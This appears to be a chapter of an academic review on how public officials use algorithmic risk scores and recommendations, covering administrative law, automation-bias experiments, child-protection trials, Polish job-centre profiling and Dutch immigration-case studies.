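People do falsify records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was for the better, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records or made them up. Override logs could also encourage the deference they are supposed to reveal, because if managers ask for reasons only when staff reject a flag, the easiest way to avoid questions is to accept it. To guard against this, an agency would have to examine a random sample of accepted flags too.

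### Cases that depend on who opens the file

Judges at the US Social Security Administration decide appeals over disability benefits. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) found that in 2018 one judge awarded benefits in 8% of cases while another in the same region awarded them in 98%. Offices assign cases at random, so judges in the same office should see similar mixes of claimants. Engstrom and Ho compared the spread of award rates with the spread expected by chance, and ruled out chance as the explanation.

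A forum that reviews one case at a time can easily miss inconsistency between judges. A judge who refuses nearly every claim may write a plausible decision each time, and a claimant has no way of knowing that another judge would have granted the claim.

Award rates alone were enough to expose these judges without an algorithm. If every judge saw the same forecast for the same kind of claim, an auditor could also identify the claims on which a strict judge departed from it, and could make a rough comparison even between offices whose claimants differ. Sharing a forecast might also make the judges' decisions more alike. The agency's Insight program already checks draft decisions for possible errors, such as a physical impairment that doesn't fit the job the judge says the claimant could do. Another program groups similar cases so that staff can work through them together. The agency reported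 7% higher productivity and 12.5% fewer errors where managers used the grouping, but those managers had volunteered, and Engstrom and Ho point out that better management might explain the gains.

A drawback of consistency is that a single mistake can affect everyone. The Center for Progressive Reform describes an algorithm in Arkansas that reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". A careless nurse might have made that mistake with one patient, but a program will repeat it for every patient with the same entry on the form until somebody corrects the rule.

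Officials may also become consistent because they have stopped using their own judgment. Engstrom and Ho warn that staff with crushing caseloads and high quotas will be tempted to approve whatever the model predicts. The 8% judge and the 98% judge would then produce similar figures, and the agency would seem to have eliminated the arbitrariness even though its officials were no longer reviewing cases for themselves.

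An agency that uses an algorithm to assist its officials can set aside a random sample of cases for them to decide without it. If the assisted decisions start to differ from the unassisted ones, the agency knows that something has changed and can investigate. The comparison can expose an outdated model, harm to a particular group, or officials who defer too much to the algorithm. Deciding the sampled cases also keeps staff in practice. However, the people in the sample lose any benefit the algorithm would have brought them, and a difference between the two sets of decisions doesn't by itself show which set is right.

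### One design choice that a forum can question

Bovens and Zouridis feared that discretion would pass to designers who answer to nobody. Defenders of algorithms can accept that discretion moves to designers and argue that it is easier to examine there. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police department that wants to recruit good officers. A human recruiter can leave "good" undefined, but the designer of a model has to specify whether it means making arrests or building rapport with the community. If the designer chooses arrests, the model will favour recruits who are likely to make them. Anyone who learns of this choice can object to it, and one successful objection changes how every applicant is ranked.

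An agency that uses a model to flag "likely fraud" has to choose whether that means a court conviction, an overpayment or a past investigator's suspicion. A parliamentary committee could ask the agency about that choice in an afternoon, but it would need to go through thousands of files to learn what a few hundred caseworkers each mean by "suspicious". An outside auditor with the same data could also train a second model to predict the same outcome, and check whether the agency's model predicts much worse than it should.

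This reply works only where the choice is made in one place and written down. It would fail for the complicated Dutch tax and child benefit systems. An agency can also change its target. Engstrom and Ho recall that Sunnyvale, a Californian city famous in the 1990s for measuring its own performance, changed the weights in its index when the score fell, and later dropped the overall measure. A published definition of fraud would need protection from such quiet revision, and the kind of commitment that Kroll and colleagues propose could provide it.

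### What administrative law can already handle

If existing law can hold agencies to account for their algorithms, much of the critics' alarm is premature. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argue that responsible use of machine learning fits comfortably within American administrative and constitutional law. Courts already review decisions based on complicated models and expect agencies to explain their assumptions and methods. In one such case, the court insisted that responsibility for the policy "remains with the agency rather than the computer". Coglianese and Lehr conclude that an agency using machine learning would have to disclose what the algorithm optimises, how it does so and which variables it uses, but would not have to give an intuitive account of each prediction.

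On fair procedure, Coglianese and Lehr rely on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about disability benefits. Courts applying it weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government. In *Mathews*, appeals had reversed 3.3% of decisions, and the Court allowed the agency to stop payments without first holding a hearing. Courts have treated error rates of around 50% as too high. Between those figures, rulings are inconsistent. One court called 18.96% a slight risk, while a judge in another case treated 11.67% as a high one. Coglianese and Lehr expect algorithms to do well under this test because agencies can measure their errors in advance. They add that reversal rates leave out people who never appeal, which makes them hard to compare with an algorithm's measured error rate.

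They also list several limits. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which gave welfare recipients the right to appear in person before the official who decides their case, may still prevent agencies from relying on machine learning for state welfare benefits. Few claimants could challenge a model without expert help, and agencies may withhold trade secrets. The argument also depends heavily on judges' habit of deferring to agencies on technical questions, and a sceptical court could defer less.

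Engstrom and Ho are much less satisfied with current law. A person who loses disability benefits can go to court, but the usual remedy is to reverse that one decision and leave the program unchanged. If Insight mishandled claims from people with chronic back pain, each of them might have to sue separately. A company that an enforcement algorithm has singled out generally can't challenge the selection until its case is over, when a court may dismiss the flaw as harmless. Engstrom and Ho do think an algorithm with a stated objective could give judges something to review that an official's private weighing of factors does not. But courts might then review agencies with readable tools and not those with opaque ones, which would reward agencies for using opaque tools.

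Other scholars doubt that courts will have enough to review. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) summarises work by Calo and Citron, who found that automated tools can leave too little on record for a judge to scrutinise. AUSPUBLAW relays a warning that a lazy appeal referee could approve an AI ruling that no court could then overturn, because courts tend to accept referees' findings of fact.

The lawsuit over the humanities grants went better for the people affected. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had merely provided context. According to Ascher, the court replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and it treated the classifications as the government's own. The case was unusually easy because the prompt itself revealed the motive.

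*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) suggested that responsible use of algorithms might serve democratic accountability better than the status quo. Coglianese's later post, *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, distinguishes narrow tools from general-purpose chatbots, which it compares to overconfident cab drivers. ChatGPT will readily recommend lowering the American limit for ozone from 70 to 60 parts per billion, but the head of the Environmental Protection Agency could not lawfully cite that answer as the sole basis for a new rule. An agency can validate a narrow tool by checking it against thousands of similar cases, but it sets a national ozone limit only rarely and has to study the consequences itself.

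*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes to build validation into judicial review. Courts would defer to agencies that audit their AI systems properly and be more sceptical of those that don't, so judges wouldn't have to become experts in machine learning. The woman's lawyer might then spend more time arguing about whether the agency had ever tested the program that flagged her than about the flag itself.

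## Whether officials follow recommendations or judge for themselves

An agency cannot learn how busy caseworkers will respond to a program's flags by testing the program on old cases. The arguments for and against using these programs both depend on that response. Critics such as Green expect most caseworkers to accept the flag, so that the person who answers to the ombudsman has no judgement of their own to defend. Defenders want managers and auditors to review both acceptances and overrides, which is useful only if caseworkers considered the cases themselves. Researchers have studied the question using survey experiments, recordings of real meetings, field trials and government statistics.

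### A school board with three teachers

Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher with a good record and reputation, lost her job because of an algorithm's score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, modelled three survey experiments on her case. Each participant played a member of a Dutch school board, a role open to ordinary citizens. The board had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two.

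A table showed a short written assessment of each teacher by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well she would perform. All participants read that the scores were 95% accurate, but half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced them and half read that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so the score and the assessment always conflicted. Participants followed the score if they dropped the teacher who had scored 4.

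Earlier experiments had compared people who saw an algorithm's advice with people who saw no advice, so they could not show whether people deferred to the machine in particular or would defer to any expert. This study compared advice from an algorithm with advice from consultants, and automation bias would lead participants to follow the algorithm more often.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
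|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| 2, March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

The odds ratio divides the odds of following the algorithm by the odds of following the consultants, so automation bias would push it above 1. It stayed close to 1 in the first two experiments, and in the third the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants. In the first two experiments combined, the share following the advice was 11.1% for the algorithm and 10.5% for the consultants. The confidence interval for the pooled odds ratio reaches 1.48, at which calling the source an algorithm would raise the share from 10.5% to about 15%. The experiments therefore make a large automation bias unlikely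 in this setting but don't rule out a modest one.

In every group, between 77% and 89% of participants dropped the teacher with the worst written assessment. They did not defer to the score, but most of them relied on the personnel officer's judgment rather than their own. It is unclear whether they were right, since anybody who believed the 95% figure had a good reason to follow the score.

The experiments also test only part of what automation bias means. Participants saw the contrary evidence in the same table as the score, whereas a caseworker with two hundred flags has to open each file to find it, and might not look. The participants had also never used the scores before. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that deference might grow as officials get used to a system that is usually right, as pilots have with automated navigation. Reliance can also fade. They cite Stevenson's 2018 study of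 Kentucky, where judges released more defendants before trial once they had to consult a risk score, but the effect had almost disappeared within a few years.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, or following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. For half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. The other half saw a typical Dutch surname. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dropped the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 8.6% dropped the one with the Dutch surname.

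The evidence for this gap is weak. The odds ratio was 1.50, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 2.40. The result was significant at the 5% level on the one-sided test that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered in advance (p = 0.042), but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.083). When they excluded people who had not read the task properly, the gap narrowed to 9.5% against 7% and was no longer significant.

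Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had also expected an algorithm to make selective adherence worse. They drew on Cummings's idea of a moral buffer, reasoning that people might feel freer to act on a prejudice when a score seems neutral. Instead, the Moroccan surname had a larger effect when the scores came from consultants, raising the share from 6.2% to 12.9%, than when they came from an algorithm, where it rose from 10.6% to 11.6%. The difference between those two effects could easily be chance (p = 0.147). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence persists when an algorithm gives the advice, but an increase of one percentage point is weak evidence for that on its own.

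The pattern reversed among the civil servants, who dropped the teacher with the Moroccan surname in 5.0% of cases and the one with the Dutch surname in 8.3%, a significant difference (p = 0.020).

### Whether a scandal changed the civil servants' answers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' answers to the timing of the survey, which went out in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. In that scandal, tax officials relied on an algorithm that used nationality to flag applicants. About 63% of the civil servants said they knew of public bodies using algorithms, and 33% mentioned the scandal when asked for an example.

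The best evidence that the scandal made people wary of algorithms comes from the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used them. If the explanation is right, those who had missed the scandal should have been less wary. In that group, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, which is not a significant difference.

But 498 people are too few to settle the matter. If half of them saw each kind of score, the confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 points against the algorithm to 3 points in its favour. The gap in the full sample was 3.8 points against the algorithm, well inside that range, so the civil servants who had not heard of such algorithms may have been just as wary as the rest. Civil servants who follow news about algorithms may also have been more sceptical of them before the scandal.

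The reversal over surnames is even harder to attribute to the scandal. Civil servants may discriminate less because of their training, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this, since other researchers have found discrimination among trained officials. The participants may instead have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially because the invitation came from a survey panel linked to the government that employs them. Nobody ran the experiment with civil servants before the scandal, so there is no baseline. Researchers could help test the scandal's effect by repeating the experiment with the same panel some years later, or with civil servants in a country that had no such scandal. If the scandal was the cause, the wariness should be weaker in both groups.

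### Child protection meetings in Douglas County

Child protection staff in Douglas County, Colorado, let researchers film them as they decided real cases. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 referrals (reports of possible child abuse or neglect). For each one, a team of caseworkers decided whether to send an investigator or "screen out" the referral, taking no further action.

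The county had just introduced a tool that used 460 variables to estimate the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years, expressed as a score from 1 to 20. The county chose at random which teams could see the score, so only some of the 207 discussions involved one. Teams with access discussed the family's history and the new report and reached a view before they looked up the score and made a final decision. They took about 12 minutes per referral on average.

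When the score matched the teams' view, they said so and moved on. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated them. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were later removed from home, but the teams discussed only the score.

Caseworkers talked for longer when a score conflicted with their own view, usually about what was wrong with the score. They argued that the tool relied too heavily on the past, gave too much weight to certain facts such as a parent's drinking, and did not account for context. One team screened out a report of suspected neglect despite a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the score was too high because it did not reflect the nuances of parenting. The caseworker pointed out that nothing in the report suggested the boy was malnourished, and that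 he was given soap to wash with.

The teams changed their decision only twice. In one instance, they had screened out an allegation of physical abuse for lack of information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, they had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A caseworker who saw the score of 20 was uncomfortable with that decision, and the team asked the colleagues on the open case to look into the new allegation too.

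In a regression, the scores were not significantly associated with the teams' decisions (p = 0.72). The sample is too small to rule out a moderate association, but the transcripts make it very unlikely that the teams deferred strongly to the scores.

These caseworkers could have given an ombudsman reasons of their own, and some of their reasons for discounting the score were sound. For example, they were right that the tool did not take the new report into account. Other reasons were guesswork. Several caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the tool did not use criminal records, and some admitted they had not read the training material. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that matched its own judgment. If both were wrong in the same way, the score would only have made the team more confident.

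The staff knew that researchers were watching, and the tool was new to them. Nobody followed up on what happened to the children, so the recordings also cannot show whether the teams were right to keep their decisions.

### Trials that followed the children

The recordings came from a larger randomised trial in Douglas County, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman reported in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They suggest caseworkers worried more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary visit.

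Grimon and Mills (2025) add in *Better Together?* that the score slightly shortened discussions, but the trial was too weak to detect effects on children's outcomes. The pandemic disrupted the trial. Because the trial assigned the score by team and day, a family first referred to a team without the score might later be referred to a team with it, which blurred the comparison.

Grimon and Mills ran a trial in another Colorado county and assigned whole households, so a family stayed in the same group if somebody reported it again. The trial lasted 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people, led by a supervisor, could see a similar score for half the households and faced no penalty for ignoring it. They wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

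The researchers then linked the children to statewide hospital records. Where teams had access to the score, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The number of children in the worst 1% of that index fell by about 60%, although Grimon and Mills had not planned that analysis in advance.

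The teams got these results without investigating more families and without simply following the scores. Children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. Instead, investigations shifted towards children whose hospital records showed signs of harm, whatever their score. The teams' notes suggest that staff could pay more attention to what had changed because the score summed up a family's history, which they otherwise had to piece together from old records. State law required staff to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no history and a low score. A family with a long history and a high score did not need a visit if the new report described nothing that counted as abuse or neglect.

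This strengthens the case for decision support, because caseworkers who use a score this way can still explain each decision in their own terms. It also makes auditing harder, since an auditor who only checked how often decisions agreed with the scores would have concluded that the tool made no difference.

The result for the combined index only just reached statistical significance, and hospital visits are an indirect measure of abuse. Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but the trial had no group in which the algorithm alone decided cases, so the estimate relies on statistical modelling.

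The trial in Northampton County had somewhat different results. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but treated lower-risk children much as before. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The supervisors' decisions moved toward the score only for the highest-risk children, where the Douglas County teams had also paid it the most attention.

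The two Colorado counties may have differed partly because their teams saw the score at different times. Teams in Douglas County saw it after they had reached a view, when it could do little except confirm or contradict that view. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, a team member looked up the score after reading out the report and before the team deliberated, so it could shape the discussion. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

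Snow's interviews with public officials elsewhere, reported in *From satisficing to artificing*, also found that few deferred to algorithmic tools. Officials mostly combined the tools with their own judgement, and some ignored them. But interviews depend on what officials notice and are willing to admit about themselves.

*Routinized Deference* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from national child protection data for 2010 to 2023. It compares American agencies before and after they adopted screening algorithms with agencies that had not adopted them. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, but the share of allegations that investigators substantiated fell considerably. The paper's explanation is that staff under time pressure start to verify the algorithm's recommendations instead of analysing cases. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not show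 it directly, because they record what agencies decided and not how caseworkers reached the decisions. In the Douglas County recordings, by contrast, caseworkers analysed cases and disputed the score, but the recordings cover only one county, where staff had time to talk.

### Profiling in Polish job centres

Counsellors in Poland's job centres had far less time. From 2014 to 2019 they used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to their supposed "employment potential". The program put about a third of them in the third profile, which in practice meant almost no help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the program scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records. The counsellor asked the other 16 questions and matched each reply to one of a fixed list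 of options.

Counsellors were allowed to change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Almost half of them (49.3%) had done so at least once, but hardly any did so often. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, so changing just one person's profile would give an override rate of 0.43%.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were reluctant to override the profiling program even though they were critical of it, so satisfaction with the program is a poor explanation for their reluctance. In an official evaluation described in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

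Some counsellors got the result they wanted without an override. Homelessness was not on the list of reasons why somebody might struggle to find work, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the only problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if the problem was personal hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever their automated score. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes something similar in child welfare, where caseworkers with no autonomy could exercise discretion only by gaming the algorithm.

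Officials who choose the inputs to get a certain output are judging for themselves, but in a way that hides it. The record shows that the counsellor accepted the computer's profile. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right of appeal against the profile. This is probably the worst arrangement in this section for accountability, because the official has discretion but the software appears to have made the decision.

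### How an office produces deference

Polish counsellors had several reasons to leave a profile alone that had nothing to do with trusting computers.

Lack of time was the most obvious obstacle to counsellors judging for themselves. In December 2014 the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. A counsellor might not learn enough about a person in that time to know that the profile was wrong.

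Overriding the profile also took more effort than accepting it. The counsellor had to type a justification only for an override, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. If writing the justification took five minutes, an override would have roughly doubled the time spent on a case while the next person waited.

AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. A counsellor who accepted a wrong profile could blame the program, but one who changed a correct profile had only their own typed justification as a defence. Counsellors might therefore have found it safer to accept a result even when they thought it was probably wrong.

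*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) identifies the same risk in Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefits. The public description of Avola stresses that caseworkers have the final say. A staff member from a civil society organisation objected that this leaves out caseworkers' working conditions, since they might be short of time and might have to justify any disagreement with the tool to quality assurance staff. The paper analyses what could go wrong, so it does not establish how often caseworkers hold back from disagreeing.

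This kind of deference differs from automation bias, where an official trusts the program too much and better training might help. An official who has many reasons not to object needs more time, an easier way to disagree, and a manager who asks about accepted recommendations as well as rejected ones. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected these conditions. Drawing on the Polish case, the paper groups them into policy, organisational, professional and technological factors.

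The differences between Polish offices support this view. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer made the final decision in many offices, but in others staff treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. All the offices used the same software, so the difference cannot come from the software.

Colorado's teams worked under almost opposite conditions to Poland's counsellors. They could argue with colleagues, a supervisor was in the room, and nobody required them to act on a score. The form of the output also mattered. A Polish profile took effect unless the counsellor changed it, while a Colorado score had no effect until the team made a decision. But nobody has randomly varied workload, paperwork or supervision in either place, so how much each contributes is unknown.

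### What a simulation with language models can add

*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, varied some of these conditions using language models in place of officials. Four open-source models reviewed welfare applications over 12 runs and made 16,070 decisions. A separate set of equations tracked how each simulated reviewer divided its attention and how its trust in the algorithm changed.

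In some runs the reviewer saw the algorithm's recommendation before forming a provisional assessment, and in others afterwards. Seeing it first reduced the share of errors corrected in routine cases by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points, depending on the model. A more accurate algorithm also made reviewers more dependent on it in unusual cases when they saw the recommendation first, but not when they assessed the case first. The paper calls the overall process an "optimisation trap", in which an official keeps the formal power to decide while the design of the work gradually eliminates any real review.

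The simulation can show that this process is possible under the paper's assumptions, and that the effect of seeing the recommendation first does not depend on one particular model. It cannot show how large the effect would be among people. A language model may rely on an earlier recommendation simply because of how it processes text, and it has no job or income at risk. The results on trust and attention also depend partly on the equations the researchers chose. The paper presents its numbers as a source of hypotheses, not as estimates of human behaviour.

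An agency could test one of those hypotheses cheaply by randomly assigning caseworkers to see the flag before or after they record an initial judgment, then comparing how many errors each group catches. Douglas County already had its teams reach a judgment first, and they rarely deferred to the score. But it had no comparison group that saw the score first, so its results don't show whether the order was the reason.

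### What a low override rate leaves open

An override rate of 0.58% looks like proof that officials rubber-stamp whatever the computer proposes. It could also mean that the computer is nearly always right. In the earlier notation, where *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, and officials accept a share *a* of the right ones and *b* of the wrong ones,

override rate = *p*·(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *b*)

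The agency knows the number on the left, but many combinations of *p*, *a* and *b* produce it. The table shows three imaginary offices that each handle 10,000 cases and override 58 recommendations.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong ones that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate program, attentive staff | 58 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor program, staff override only when they are sure | 3,000 | 58 | 0 | 2,942 |
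| Poor program, staff override at random | 3,000 | 17 | 41 | 2,983 |

An estimate of the error rate limits the share of errors that officials could have caught. Each correction takes an override, so that share is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. Polish counsellors overrode 0.58% of profiles, so if 10% of profiles were wrong, they openly corrected at most 5.8% of the errors.

There are good reasons to doubt that the Polish program was nearly always right, although nobody has published an error rate for it and it is not obvious what a person's correct profile would be. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the program failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead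 of to the results of analysis. Given these flaws and the complaints from staff, the first office in the table is a poor match for Poland.

Even if the error rate were known, the override rate would not show whether officials deferred or agreed. Suppose two caseworkers each review 1,000 flags and override 20. The first looks at every file and disagrees with only those 20 flags, and so never defers. The second disagrees with 100 flags but defers on 80 of them. Both have an override rate of 2%, and a log containing only final decisions would not distinguish them.

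To tell them apart, the agency has to record what each caseworker thought before seeing the flag and get an independent review of the cases where they changed their minds. If most of the 80 claimants had committed fraud, the second caseworker was right to defer, and the program had improved the decisions.

Recording a first view takes time and may change how people work, perhaps for the better. A random sample of cases decided without the recommendation, like the control group in Grimon and Mills's trial, would show the program's influence on the whole office, including influence that override logs would miss. It would not show which caseworker deferred in which case. Where staff enter the data themselves, as in Poland, the agency should also record every change to the answers and look for staff who adjust them until the result changes.

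The most direct way to measure *b* is to give caseworkers recommendations that are known to be wrong. Doing that with live claims would put people's rent at risk, but an agency could use closed files for which reviewers have already found the right answer. It would have to mix them into the ordinary workload, because staff who know which files are a test will probably read them more carefully.

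## Whether explanations help officials catch wrong recommendations

Janssen and colleagues tested whether explanations make a program's mistakes easier to catch, as many people expect, using Dutch immigration cases in which the program's suggestions were wrong half the time. They concluded that explanations combined with experience help people detect wrong suggestions. Their results are encouraging about showing people the program's rules, but they don't show that rules and experience work in combination. Later experiments suggest that explanations often lead people to accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

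### Thirty immigration cases

The Dutch immigration service has used an automated decision system since 2010. Janssen and colleagues analysed its rules and wrote realistic applications for asylum and residence permits, with details such as the applicant's country of origin, income, religion and reasons for coming. They kept only cases whose outcome nobody contested, so that each had a correct answer. Participants read the relevant law and then granted or refused 30 applications, without receiving feedback or being able to ask for more information.

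One group decided without an algorithm. A second saw a suggestion based on business rules and could look up the rules and data behind it. A third saw a machine-learning model's suggestion with a confidence score but no reasons. The two programs were wrong equally often. The rules failed on exceptions that nobody had coded, the model had been trained partly on skewed data, and the researchers also entered some wrong details about applicants. The table shows the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

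| Participants | No algorithm | Machine learning, with certainty figure | Business rules, with rules visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| Gap | 4.00 | 3.04 | 2.94 |

Scores rose with either algorithm, and most with the visible business rules. They also varied less. Among inexperienced participants, the variance fell from 14.92 without an algorithm to 7.43 with machine learning and 6.37 with business rules, although part of that drop may be because higher scores leave less room to differ.

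The researchers could not find enough immigration officials, so they mostly recruited master's students on programmes that lead to government work. A few civil servants did the same task with similar results, but too few for a statistical comparison. "Experienced" participants were those who had applied for a Dutch residence permit themselves, in practice international students. They knew the procedure from the applicant's side, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have decided such cases for years.

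### Why scores rose when half the suggestions were wrong

It is odd that the suggestions helped, because they were right half the time, which is no better than chance when the choice is between granting and refusing. Anyone who followed every suggestion would have got 15 cases right, far fewer than inexperienced participants got right on their own.

The accuracy formula narrows down the possible reasons. If *a* is the share of right suggestions that people accept and *b* the share of wrong ones, then with half the suggestions right,

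final accuracy = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*)/2

If an algorithm only makes people more compliant, *a* and *b* rise by the same amount and accuracy does not change. Participants with an algorithm must therefore have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Being able to rule out compliance is a strength of the design, because in experiments where the advice is mostly right, people can improve their scores just by agreeing more often.

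This could have happened if participants learned to recognise when suggestions were likely to be wrong. Many errors came from exceptions and ambiguous descriptions, so participants could have distrusted the suggestions in such cases and used them elsewhere. The certainty figure could also have helped if it was lower for wrong suggestions, but Janssen and colleagues don't report whether it was.

The business rules also put the relevant law next to each case, which may have worked as a checklist. If so, the suggestion itself might have contributed nothing. To find out, researchers would need to add a group that sees the rules without a suggestion.

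Even a suggestion that contains no information can improve decisions by making people recheck their answers. Suppose someone working alone gets 21 of the 30 cases right. Random suggestions would contradict about 15 of their answers, of which about 10.5 would be right and 4.5 wrong. If rechecking corrects half of those wrong answers and spoils one in twenty of the right ones, the score rises by about 1.7, close to the 1.93 that inexperienced participants gained with machine learning.

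The groups may also have differed in who finished the task. Several participants quit because it took too long, and others because they disliked having to choose. If weaker participants were more likely to quit when they also had to deal with an algorithm, their leaving would have raised that group's average score.

The totals also don't show how many wrong suggestions people caught. Inexperienced participants with machine learning would have got about 23 cases right if they had accepted 95% of the right suggestions and 41% of the wrong ones, or 77% of the right ones and 23% of the wrong ones. Janssen and colleagues infer from the higher totals with business rules that people found more mistakes, but rejecting fewer right suggestions could have raised the totals just as much.

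### How much the visible rules contributed

For explanations, the most important comparison is between business rules and machine learning, where the average difference was 1.15 cases out of 30. If all 180 results came from different people, the published variances give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.2 cases. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03) but not after a standard correction for comparing three pairs of conditions.

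Janssen and colleagues report F values of 421.42 for experience and 86.42 for the type of support. An F value compares the differences between group averages with a measure of background variation. They used the interaction mean square (1.18) as that measure, but the usual choice for a design like this is the variation among people within each group (8.33), which gives F values of about 60 and 12. Both are still far larger than chance would produce, so the error does not overturn either result. But the F value of 12 shows only that there is some difference among the three conditions, and most of that difference is between having an algorithm and having none.

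The number of participants is also unclear. The setup lists 180 results, with 30 in each combination of experience and support, but Janssen and colleagues also write that they recruited until they had 30 experienced and inexperienced participants in total. If 60 people each took part in all three conditions, the experience gap is based on only those 60 people. The gap would still be statistically significant, since dividing its F value by three leaves about 20. Comparing rules with machine learning would require an analysis that tracks each person across conditions, which the published averages don't allow.

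Even if the difference is real, the explanations may not have caused it. People who were given business rules saw the rules and the input data, had no certainty figure, and faced different kinds of errors. A rule's failure to allow for an obvious exception may be easier to catch than a model's mistake about a subtle one. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same suggestions but show only some people the reasons.

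Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, tested this with loan applications. They divided 288 people into six groups, each of which decided eight applications after a practice round. One group had no AI. The other five saw the same AI predictions with a certainty figure, and four of these also saw an explanation, which was of a different kind for each group and included if-then rules for one. None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy. Each group had about 48 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The if-then rules were also approximations, generated afterwards to describe a statistical model, whereas business rules are the program's actual instructions.

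The certainty figure had a much clearer effect. The odds that people agreed with a prediction were about 3.4 times as high when the figure was high as when it was low. But only two of the four high-certainty predictions were right, compared with three of the four low-certainty ones. People accepted wrong predictions with a high figure and rejected right ones with a low figure. If certainty figures had a similar effect in the immigration experiment, machine learning may have done worse there because of them rather than because it gave no reasons.

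### Whether rules and experience work together

Janssen and colleagues conclude that understanding combined with experience is the most important factor in making correct decisions with an algorithm. If the two work in combination, seeing the rules should help experienced participants more than inexperienced ones and widen the gap between them. But the gap shrank from 4.00 cases without an algorithm to 2.94 with visible rules. Inexperienced participants gained 1.20 cases when business rules replaced machine learning, and experienced participants gained 1.10.

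The test for such an interaction gave p = 0.868, so chance could easily explain the small changes in the gap. The experiment is too small to rule out an interaction. If we again assume 180 different people, it could have missed an extra benefit of up to about two cases for experienced participants. But the data show no evidence of one, and they are consistent with a simpler account in which experience and visible rules each help separately.

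The gap was also widest when there was no algorithm on the screen, so experienced participants seem to have been better at deciding immigration cases in general. The scores don't show that they were especially good at spotting bad advice.

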